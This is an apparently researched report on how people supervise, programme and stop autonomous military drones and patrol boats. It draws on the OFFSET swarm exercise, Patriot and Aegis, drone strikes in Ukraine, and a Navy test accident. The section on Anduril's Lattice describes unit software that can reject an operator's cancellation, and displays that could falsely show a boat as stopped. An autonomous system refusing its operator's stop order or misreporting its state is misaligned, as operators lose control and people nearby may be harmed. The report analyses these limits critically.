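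About 10,000 soldiers took part in an exercise with NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that they generally found its live location tracking useful. But some applications didn't show all the data they needed, connections dropped fairly often, and equipment overheated until soldiers laid wet, iced T-shirts over the antennas. The location tracking that soldiers found useful belongs to Endsley's first level, which is the least demanding for software to support.

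### How many boats fit one operator

Researchers estimate fan-out by comparing how long a unit can manage alone with how long the operator spends on it each time:

Fan-out = (time a unit can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a boat can patrol for 600 seconds before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. While the first boat patrols alone, the operator can attend to 20 others before returning to it. By this estimate, one operator can supervise 21 boats, so supervising twelve would seem easy.

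The formula assumes that the operator is ready the moment a boat needs help. If a boat waits 60 seconds for each 30-second interaction, the total is 90 seconds and the operator can handle seven boats (600/90 + 1 = 7.7). To handle twelve, the total must be about 54 seconds, so each wait can last about 24 seconds at most.

Cummings and Paul Mitchell examined these delays in 2008. A vehicle may wait because the operator is recalling what it was doing, is dealing with another vehicle, or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In their simulation, accounting for these waits reduced the estimated number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. The largest share of the waiting came from operators who had lost track of the situation. Better situation awareness can therefore raise fan-out even if the vehicles become no more capable.

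The time a boat can be left alone also changes with events. If an approaching contact cuts that time from 600 seconds to 120, then by the formula one operator can supervise five boats with no waiting, but only two with a 60-second wait. A navy that staffs its patrol for quiet nights will have too few operators when a raid begins.

### Why delays grow faster than requests

Requests for an operator's attention arrive at irregular intervals. A simple queueing model assumes that they arrive at random and that one operator handles them in order, taking 30 seconds on average but sometimes much less or more. At that average, the operator can handle at most 120 requests an hour. In this model, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is the average handling time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the operator's capacity in use.

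| Requests per boat per hour | Total for 12 boats | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 50% | 30 s |
| 8 | 96 | 80% | 2 min |
| 9 | 108 | 90% | 4 min 30 s |
| 9.5 | 114 | 95% | 9 min 30 s |

Raising the rate from eight requests per boat per hour to nine more than doubles the average wait, which then exceeds the 210 seconds between boat 7's hail and the motorboat reaching the line. At ten, the queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

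If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity. Letting urgent requests jump the queue shortens their wait, as long as the software correctly identifies them, but makes the others wait longer. The only way to keep waits short for everyone is to leave the operator with time to spare. Being idle half the time lets the operator answer boat 7 within half a minute, though an accountant may see that time as wasted.

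### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

One field exercise seems to contradict these calculations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its OFFSET programme in November 2021 with an exercise in a mock town at the Army's Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

Their team flew small quadcopters and drove small ground robots through the town to find and deal with mock threats. One operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software then chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. Much of the mission ran from a plan written in advance. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, a count of available vehicles, notices of new threats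 and disabled vehicles, and a list of tasks under way. A computer voice announced failures.

Two people took turns in the role. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. They wore a chest sensor for heart rate, breathing and posture, and usually a microphone, while a separate meter recorded noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate their workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

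Over twelve shifts, the team collected 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 were in overload. Adams and colleagues report this share as 3.2%, although the counts give 3.1%. Either figure amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

That half-hour of overload came in clusters. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the operator launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came later, while the operator was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many needed new batteries. A low average can therefore hide a loss of control, as it would if a harbour operator were overloaded for only 3% of a year but always during attacks.

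The figure of 100 vehicles also needs qualification. On 16 November, one operator deployed 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but about 30 were simulated and not all were deployed at the same time. In the largest shift, two days later, the team placed 140 real vehicles in the launch area and added 50 simulated ones. Two operators divided the town between them and deployed 110 vehicles in total. One said sharing the work made it easier, while the other found it harder because of the extra talking.

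The operator also had help from other team members, who watched for danger, changed batteries and relayed instructions about what to do next. The buildings and mock enemies carried AprilTags, printed square codes that a camera can read easily, so the software could usually identify them without difficulty. An unidentified motorboat has no such label, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors could raise the operator's workload.

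The workload estimates also lack a measurement of visual workload, even though the operator depended heavily on vision. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress appears to have pushed the estimates of physical workload too high. The overload figure could therefore be too high or too low.

The operators said afterwards that when the network slowed down, vehicle positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date, yet the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," one operator recalled. At another point, the software could assign real aircraft to tasks meant for simulated ones, so the operator had to pick out the simulated aircraft by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area.

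On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, some quadcopters began to fall just after launch, while the display was receiving no position reports. The operator began ordering the rest of that model home about six minutes after launch, once the reports had returned. Earlier in the same shift, while the network was failing, an overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, the longest of the exercise.

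### Finishing the mission is a different test

OFFSET is good evidence that one well-trained person can direct a large group through broad orders when the vehicles can look after themselves, but weaker evidence that the person understood what each vehicle was doing. A swarm can finish its mission because the plan was sound, because the vehicles cleared their own traffic jams, or because enough of them survived to make up for those that failed. Spare vehicles are an advantage, but they also hide individual mistakes from anyone who looks only at the result, as could happen if twelve patrol boats stopped every attacker but one of them rammed a fishing boat.

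Endsley devised a more direct test of situation awareness. The experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks where the units are, what they are doing and what will happen next. Quadcopters can't be paused in flight, but an exercise team could ask the operator a few such questions during the mission. At Fort Campbell, the team asked about workload, stress and fatigue roughly every ten minutes. But neither the operator nor the observer has time for questions at the moments that most need checking. On 17 November, for example, a distraction prevented a round of questions planned for a moment of high workload.

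Companies are still testing one-person control. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which lets aircraft work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft, as reported in Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. These demonstrations show that one person can command several aircraft. To test the operator's understanding, a trial would also have to introduce faults and bad proposals and count how many the operator caught in time.

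The US Air Force does not regard the problem as solved. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators (Trevithick 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are drones meant to accompany crewed jets, whose pilots would supervise them while flying and fighting. Cropsey wants their interface to be as simple as a phone's, which hides a very complex machine behind a touchscreen. That works for phones because their owners rarely need to know what is happening inside, but a pilot deciding whether to let a drone fire may need details that a simple screen leaves out, such as the age of a position report or the reason the software chose that target.

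## Actions programmed in advance

An armed force can make some decisions before a mission if the operator will have too little time to make them during it. A preprogrammed action is behaviour that people define in advance and that a unit starts by itself when a stated condition holds. It has a condition, a response, and limits of place, time and target. For example, if a patrol boat's battery falls to 20% (the condition), the boat heads for the pier (the response) but keeps out of the ferry lane (a limit). Leaving out a limit is also a decision, since a rule with no end date stays in force until someone deletes it.

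Someone programming an action in advance has to guess which contacts will appear, whereas an operator writing a task ticket usually has a particular contact in mind.

### From going home to opening fire

Preprogrammed actions fall into four kinds, which differ most in what happens when they go wrong:

| Kind | Harbour example | What starts it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety response | Return to the pier after 60 seconds without a message | The boat's software | The patrol has a gap |
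| Boundary | Stay out of the ferry lane | The boat's measured position | The boat loses a contact or meets a ferry |
| Play | Two boats escort a contact to an anchorage | The operator | The operator cancels it |
| Rule permitting force | Fire on a vessel that crosses the line | The boat's software | People may die |

The best-known safety response is for a lost link. The unit can return home, hold its position, land, or continue the mission, and an aircraft can also climb to look for a signal. None of these is safe everywhere. A drone that flies home can lead the enemy to its crew, and a boat that waits where it lost contact is easy to capture.

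A programmed response can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland and should have returned to base. Because of a software fault, it instead flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

Boundaries depend on accurate position data. If jamming shifts boat 7's satellite position reading by 300 metres, the boat can enter the ferry lane while its software still shows it outside.

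### Plays that an operator calls

The ready-made plays in the Air Force's IMPACT control station are modeled on team sports, where a captain calls a rehearsed move by name and every player knows what to do. The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out a theory of delegation based on this idea in a 2007 paper. They wanted operators to instruct machines as a supervisor instructs a capable subordinate, in as much or as little detail as the situation allows.

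A play consists of smaller tasks that the operator can open and change. "Escort" on a harbour patrol might mean sending two boats, hailing the contact, leading it to an anchorage and waiting there. An operator in a hurry can call the play and let the software fill in the details. With more time, the operator can require boats 3 and 4, keep them 100 metres away, or leave out the hail.

Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. An operator who specifies only the goal has less work than one who specifies every step, but can't be as sure how the software will pursue it. More competent software reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. When the level of automation is fixed, engineers choose the balance as they build the system, whereas plays let the operator choose it each time, which takes some seconds.

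In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues had people direct teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The players generally did better when they could mix plays programmed in advance with direct control of individual robots than when the interface allowed only one of the two. DARPA's swarm at Fort Campbell later used group orders similar to these plays.

Of the four kinds of programmed action, plays leave the operator the most control, because a person first judges that the play fits the situation. That judgment can be wrong, but the operator can usually see the play going badly and cancel it. If the link fails halfway through a play such as "Escort", nobody can cancel it, so each play needs its own ending written in advance, such as "release the contact after ten minutes".

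### Three rules and a storm

Suppose a staff officer writes three rules for the twelve boats in advance, to prepare for an attack in which an enemy jams the radio and sends in a fast boat packed with explosives. The commander has to sign the third rule because it would replace the commander's order that no gun may fire without a person's approval.

| Rule | Condition | Response | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
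| 1. Go home | No message from shore for 60 seconds | Return to the pier | Ends when the link returns |
| 2. Block | An unidentified vessel comes within 1,000 m of the line | The nearest boat crosses its bow and hails it twice | Outside the line only; overrides rule 1 |
| 3. Fire | An unidentified vessel crosses the line at more than 7 m/s after two hails | The nearest boat fires | Vessels under 20 m, at night, this week; overrides rule 1 |

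That night a storm brings down the radio mast ashore. A 14-metre fishing boat is running for shelter at 8 metres per second with the wind behind it. Its radio is dead, and the crew can't hear a loudspeaker over the wind.

When the link fails, the fishing boat is 1,800 metres from the line. A minute later all twelve patrol boats turn for the pier, crowding the entrance that the fishing boat is trying to reach. A hundred seconds after the link failed, the fishing boat is 1,000 metres from the line, and the nearest patrol boat turns back, cuts across the fishing boat's bow and hails it. The skipper can't stop or turn side-on to the waves without risking a capsize. At 225 seconds, after two hails, the fishing boat crosses the line at 8 metres per second and the patrol boat opens fire.

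All three rules worked as the officer wrote them. The operator ashore played no part in carrying them out and was still looking at positions from before the mast fell.

The officer could switch off rule 3 in high winds. That would save this crew, but not the crew of a boat that races in on a calm night with a fire aboard. Another option is to let the patrol boats block other vessels when the link is lost, but never fire. An attacker who jams the radio would then have a better chance of getting through, but the patrol would not shoot at strangers while nobody was watching. The commander can weigh that tradeoff in advance without having to foresee the storm.

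### Control moves to the person who writes the rule

Someone who writes a rule in advance has more time to think but knows less about the case it will be applied to. The officer who wrote this rule had hours to consider it, could telephone a lawyer or a harbour pilot, and could change any word, but knew nothing about this particular fishing boat. If the link had been working, the operator would have known far more about the boat, perhaps from seeing nets on the deck, but would have had two or three minutes to act.

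That exchange gets worse as the rule ages. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that something the rule depends on will change, such as the ferry timetable or the fishing season. The chance that nothing has changed is 98% after one day, 87% after a week, 55% after a month and 16% after three months. Real changes don't arrive so evenly, and some don't matter. But a commander who renews rule 3 every week without asking what has changed will soon be relying on outdated information about the harbour.

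A rule's effect can also change without anyone editing the rule. In rules 2 and 3, "unidentified" means anything the recognition software can't identify. If a technician installs a new version that is worse at recognising wooden hulls, rule 3 will cover more fishing boats than it did when the commander signed it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The two Patriot accidents of 2003 show the danger of taking old settings into a new war. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, regardless of what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. The battery's crew had been trained more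 to recognise threats than to spot false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, in *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared on 2 April and an order came to make the launchers ready. One battery was still set to fire automatically, a setting chosen earlier, so when its crew made the launchers ready, the missiles launched and killed the pilot of the F/A-18. The crew had not meant to fire.

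In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in the Iraq war, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. Largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile raid, when nearly everything coming in is hostile, but friendly aircraft made up nearly all the traffic over Iraq. If software mistook one in a thousand of those sorties for a missile, it would report 41 false missiles, compared with nine real attacks.

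Scharre contrasts this with what he saw on US Navy ships with Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radars to its missiles. Aegis crews write "doctrine statements", rules that set out which tracked objects count as threats and how the ship responds. They can choose anything from manual firing to a fully automatic mode for emergencies. In Scharre's account, crews fit the statements to the mission and test them beforehand, the captain approves them, and a physical switch can keep the missiles from firing. The captain treats automatic fire as a personal decision made in advance, so somebody aboard knows what the rules contain and why.

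Part of the difference may come from the setting. An Aegis ship has a large, experienced crew and a captain close to the consoles, which a Patriot battery can't match. Aegis was also involved in a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's instruments correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors reported it descending, and the captain approved the shot. The comparison is a good argument for fitting rules to the place and rehearsing them, though it can't show how many lives this saves.

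### A commander's advance directive

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes writing such decisions into a formal document, the "advance control directive". The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign the control directive before deployment, and it would govern the machines when they were out of contact, or when they acted too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The argument for it has six main premises:

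1. Training can speed up practised reactions, but not careful moral and legal reasoning. That reasoning has to happen outside the rush of events.
2. People can be responsible for results that come long after a decision. Someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later.
3. Responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. Commanders can meet these conditions beforehand, with expert advice and simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones.
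4. Trust between people and machines can take the form of an explicit contract, which investigators can examine after an incident.
5. Medicine already has such a contract, made at one time to direct what others do later, with death among the possible results.
6. International law does not rule out distance in place and time between a commander and a weapon, provided an identifiable person directs the weapon and answers for it.

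Devitt concludes that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification and the limits. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and appetite for risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep. Devitt does not argue that any particular weapon is justified, and leaves the legal requirements to each state. The less controversial examples include robots sent into tunnels to find trapped miners.

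The fifth premise is the weakest, because advance care directives have a poor record. As Devitt acknowledges, extensive research has not linked them to better outcomes, since illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors didn't discuss. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for. But restricting a machine's functions doesn't make its surroundings predictable. The patrol boats performed only three functions, and the weather still led to something unexpected.

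A doctor or relative reading a patient's medical directive at the bedside can see when its wording doesn't fit the case. Nobody can do this for boat 7 while its link is lost, so its directive has to be much better than a patient's to do the same job.

Informed consent raises a different problem. Medical directives carry more legal weight when the patient has had repeated, detailed conversations with experts, and misleading information can undermine them. Devitt applies the same test to commanders and argues that one who was told only some of the facts has not freely agreed to what follows. The commander's signature on rule 3 is therefore weak evidence of consent if nobody mentioned the trouble with wet wooden hulls. Devitt wants lawyers, engineers and simulation experts to work through the scenarios with the commander, which could reveal such a flaw. She also expects armed forces to build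 up a library of documents so that later directives take less work. That is sensible, but later commanders may read a reused document less closely than the first one did.

The comparison also fails because patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, while the fishing crew agreed to nothing. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders are not in physical danger, and replies that they risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or allowed something wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the crew still has no say. A directive can establish who made the decision, but the killing needs a separate justification.

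Conditions may also change after the commander has signed the directive. A patient who can still communicate may revise a directive, but the machine in Devitt's scheme cannot depart from its authorised actions. Her own military examples count against such rigidity. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. As a remedy, Devitt proposes that the machine compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive. However, she also describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is a cardboard cut-out, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. A boat whose camera makes such errors may also not detect that conditions differ from those the commander approved.

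Simulation can expose some of these failures. One American wargaming tool that Devitt describes adds sensor errors and message delays to show how subordinates acting on bad data depart from the commander's intent. Staff could run rule 3 a thousand times with blurred camera images and no radio contact before anyone signed it. They would discover the problem with the fishing boat only if the simulation included vessels with good reasons to ignore a hail.

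Devitt also points out that a directive has to cover what the machine should not do, and asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded vessel should stop to help, even if stopping reveals its position. The harbour rules provide only for obstructing the fishing boat or firing on it, because their author was thinking only about attackers.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a test two years earlier. According to the summary of the report in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* adds that the drones switched to onboard software after launch and searched for targets inside a defined area.

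The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said there was no connection to the drones and no video. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". By that description, people had limited where the drones could attack but had set almost no limit on what they could attack. That rule would include a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, unless no such person was there or the software could tell them apart from others.

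The evidence is thin. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as an arms producer's claim, and Small Wars Journal qualifies it with "if true". Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the subject because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But he was describing something that Ukraine's current rules forbid, which would be an odd thing to invent. Without a link to the drones, nobody could have watched through their cameras as they chose the two men. According to Small Wars Journal, the test was a single event, so it is weak evidence of how such drones would behave in regular use.

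### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that software had guided the drone without a pilot. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

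DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes an attack by a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Ukrainian investigators think its operators programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where software was to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone reportedly failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people who were sheltering.

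The case for autonomy is stronger here than for Bakhmut because investigators had wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. DroneXL points out that this alone would prove little, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates on a simple autopilot. But investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run recognition software. The modules' contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read the terrain pictures used for navigation and the code that listed what to attack.

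The findings still come from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the American reporters photographed two other drones, and that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A drone's code can show which objects it could recognise, but this one hit a wall before it reached any tank, so its last choice of target is inferred.

Nothing suggests that the software selected the three people. They died because the drone flew badly during an attack on a kind of target that people had chosen. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and sees a gap in laws that depend on human intent. The gap is real, but choosing to attack a petrol station in a city is a decision about the people likely to be there. According to KQ2's *Now Russia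 and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (2026), the acting mayor counted 54 strikes aimed at the city's petrol stations in 24 days, which killed four people and injured 29. Whoever started that campaign had more influence over the deaths than the recognition software did.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said its forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August, Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from attacks by these systems.

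### When the enemy jams the link

Soldiers want drones that can act alone because a small attack drone often loses its signal as it descends towards the target, where the enemy's jammers are closest. If it is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres per second, it needs another 20 seconds to reach the target. Without onboard guidance it will probably miss, and the crew will have to send another drone and expose itself again.

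Software that follows a target a person has already chosen solves much of this problem. Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, held a large trial of modules with this software against moving ground targets, partly so they could buy the best ones quickly. The person still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack in the last 20 seconds, even if a soldier raises his hands. The first version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, from 2012, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles that had lost contact from engaging targets an operator hadn't already selected.

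Letting drones search an area is harder to justify. Supporters can argue that the alternative is often artillery, which hits everything in the area, whether or not it is a target. That comparison may be fair on a stretch of front containing only soldiers, but it fails in a city or a busy harbour, where a commander would not be entitled to shell the whole area.

Cautious rules are also vulnerable to jamming. If every patrol boat goes home when its link fails, an enemy with one jammer can clear the harbour approach without firing a shot. A navy therefore has good reason to keep its boats on station and let them block a contact. But an enemy can also exploit permission to fire. If losing the link lets the boats shoot, an attacker can jam the radio just as a ferry or a fishing fleet comes in, so that the patrol kills civilians.

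Armed forces may not stay on the safer side of the line. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. Crossing the line is easy because the same equipment can be used on either side of it. According to DroneXL, Russia used its V2U drone on some flights only to finish attacks on targets people had picked, and on others to test self-targeting. A patrol boat could likewise use the same gun, camera and recognition software to complete a shot the operator had approved before the jamming began, or to carry out rule 3.

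## Stopping a unit or taking it over

An operator may need to intervene because an order was wrong, a programmed rule doesn't fit the situation, or the unit has developed a fault. Manufacturers and officials often promise that a person can "override" the machine, but the word covers at least five powers, and an operator may have only some of them.

| Power | Harbour example | What must work |
|---|---|---|
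| Cancelling a task | Boat 7 gives up its investigation | The request reaches the boat, its software accepts it, and the boat has something safe to do next |
| Changing a task | Boat 7 stays 400 m from the motorboat instead of 200 m | The boat receives the new version and drops the old one |
| Pausing | Boat 7 waits where it is for two minutes | The boat can hold its position, and its information is still good when it resumes |
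| Taking manual control | The operator steers boat 7 | Pictures and steering commands cross the link with little delay, the software gives up the controls, and the operator knows the boat's course and speed |
| Shutting down | Boat 7's engine stops | A switch or signal cuts the engine even if the boat's software has failed |

Cancelling a task doesn't necessarily stop the boat. If the operator cancels boat 7's investigation, the boat may turn round and head back to its station at 15 metres per second, endangering any swimmer in the water behind it.

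A paused boat has to use its engine to stay in place, because wind and tide push it along. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to circle. The contact also keeps moving during a pause. In two minutes the motorboat covers 1,200 metres, so boat 7 needs the motorboat's new position before resuming.

Shutting down is the crudest of the five options and should depend on the fewest parts. But a boat that has been shut down drifts and can't avoid a ferry, and if the same switch cuts power to its camera and radio, the operator can no longer see where it is going.

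### A cancellation that the unit can reject

Anduril's Lattice software cancels a task at once if it hasn't yet sent the order to a unit. If it has sent the order, it passes the cancellation request to the unit's software, which accepts or rejects it. Lattice sent the order to boat 7 in the same second that the operator created it, so on the patrol nearly every cancellation would be a request that the unit's software could reject. Anduril's *Cancel tasks API*, which announced the feature, accurately describes it as letting an operator "request to cancel".

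If the unit's software accepts a cancel request, the ticket closes with the code "cancelled". If it rejects the request, the ticket keeps its old status, such as "executing", and gains the code "rejected". Anduril's *CancelTask* also requires the software to attach a message explaining the rejection. Lattice returns the updated ticket in both cases, so a badly written display could treat any reply as a success and show the operator that boat 7 had stopped when it hadn't.

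Anduril's sample program for programmers has a setting that marks a task as active. While the setting is on, the program rejects every cancellation with the message "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled." Whoever starts the program chooses the setting, and the program never checks whether stopping would be dangerous. If the setting is off, the program accepts the request by changing the ticket's status, but it sends no command to an engine. A shorter sample in the same guide only writes "Cancelling task" in its log. These samples are for teaching, so an armed force would have to test whether an accepted cancellation stops its boats.

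Cancellations reach the unit over the same connection as its orders. If that connection has silently dropped, boat 7 carries on and its ticket still shows "executing", this time with no error code. A cancellation that arrives late can also cause trouble, because the operator may have since decided to let the boat continue. Lattice therefore allows a separate delivery deadline for the cancellation, since the original order's deadline has usually passed by then.

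The same connection carries requests to a unit to start, complete or cancel a task, but not to pause one. A programmer would have to build a pause from something else, such as a separate task to hold position. An operator also cannot revive a cancelled task. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, nobody can update a task once it has finished or failed, so the operator would have to create a new one.

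Investigators will want to know who cancelled an order as well as who gave it. The guide for operators' software requires each cancellation to name the person or system that requested it, but Anduril's *Cancel task*, a reference page for a version still in beta, lists the name as optional.

### Good reasons to refuse

Sometimes stopping midway is more dangerous than finishing. If boat 7 is crossing the ferry lane just ahead of a ferry, a stop would leave it in the ferry's path. A boat towing a fishing vessel off the rocks shouldn't drop the line because someone ashore pressed the wrong key. A boat's radar may also have detected a ferry that isn't yet on the operator's screen. In cases like these, rejecting the command protects people, as the operator would want.

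If the boat can refuse a stop command, the operator can only ask it to stop, and whoever wrote the conditions for refusing decides whether it does. People can still be in control if the conditions are few, the operator learns them before the patrol, and the refusal is short. With a message such as "Clearing the ferry lane, stopping in 12 seconds", the operator knows why the boat is delaying and for how long. "Task is already active" is a useless reason for refusing, because active tasks are the ones an operator needs to cancel.

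These reasons all concern movement. A similar reason for rejecting an order to hold fire is hard to find, because holding fire doesn't cause a unit to drift into anyone's path. It may let an attacker through, but that choice belongs to the operator or the commander.

Lattice's public instructions describe only one route for a stop request, but an armed force may add others. It could fit a second radio receiver wired straight to the engine cut-off, or a switch on the hull. Missile test ranges have long used flight termination systems, which let a safety officer destroy a stray missile or cut its engine with a separate radio signal. A second channel adds little if it shares an antenna or a battery with the first. It also creates a risk that a navy might accept in trials but not in combat, because an enemy who could copy the signal could stop all twelve boats.

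### 360 metres

Suppose boat 7 is running towards the motorboat at full speed when a kayak appears ahead in its camera picture. The operator decides to stop the boat, and everything works:

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 3 s | 45 m |
| The operator notices the kayak | 8 s | 120 m |
| The operator decides to stop the boat | 7 s | 105 m |
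| The order reaches the boat, and its software accepts it | 3 s | 45 m |
| The boat slows evenly to a halt | 6 s | 45 m |
| **Total** | **27 s** | **360 m** |

The boat travels at 15 metres per second for 21 seconds, then brakes for 6 seconds at an average of half that speed, so it covers 15 × (21 + 3) = 360 metres before it stops. If the kayak is 300 metres ahead, the boat reaches it after 20 seconds, one second before the order takes effect, and only collision avoidance on the boat could save the kayaker.

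Better brakes would hardly help. Halving the braking time saves about 22 metres, while halving the delay saves about 157. Here are some other changes:

| Situation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| The operator is already watching boat 7, so the delay is 10 s | 195 m |
| The operator first spends 30 s on another boat | 810 m |
| The delay is 21 s, but the boat is travelling at half speed | About 170 m |

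The 30-second delay in the second row can occur without any equipment fault, because it is the average wait in the queueing model when the operator is busy half the time. Judging by the last row, making boats slow down wherever kayaks are likely may be an easy remedy.

If an enemy starts jamming just as the operator presses the stop button at 18 seconds, the order never arrives. A boat whose lost-link response is to stop after 60 seconds without a message travels up to 1,215 metres in all: 270 before the jamming begins, up to 900 before the response starts, and 45 while braking. If the response is to return to the pier, the boat turns back instead of stopping. A jammer close to the boat can block incoming orders while the boat's own transmissions still reach the shore, so the operator may be able to see the boat moving but not stop it.

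A designer could instead make the boat stop unless it receives a "continue" signal every five seconds. That would cut the distance to 390 metres, but it would also halt the boat whenever the radio signal faded for a few seconds or an enemy jammed it.

### The runaway at Channel Islands Harbor

On 23 June 2025 a US Navy drone boat capsized the support boat towing it out of a harbour in California. The accident happened during a test for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of aerial and maritime drones by August 2025. The fullest account is in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026).

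Support boats were towing several Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot boats made by BlackSea Technologies. Some ran autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris, and others ran Anduril's. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was off. Nobody was supposed to turn it on until the GARCs were well out to sea, and a safety lock was meant to prevent it from coming on early.

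An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of the L3Harris boats a message that disabled the lock, and the boat's autonomy came on. In that mode its software required it to stay 80 metres away from every other object, and the nearest object was the boat towing it. The drone sped off with the tow line still attached, surged and slowed, and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then came back at speed towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain drove his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes, and the man was not seriously hurt.

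The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and that the trial had stopped for a safety review (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. L3Harris told Manson that the operator responsible wasn't its employee.

The mistaken message explains how the lock came off, but not fully why the autonomy then started. A person with direct knowledge of the accident told Reuters that human error and software failures were both to blame, including poor communication between the boat's onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This combination fits Manson's account better than a mistake on the dock alone would.

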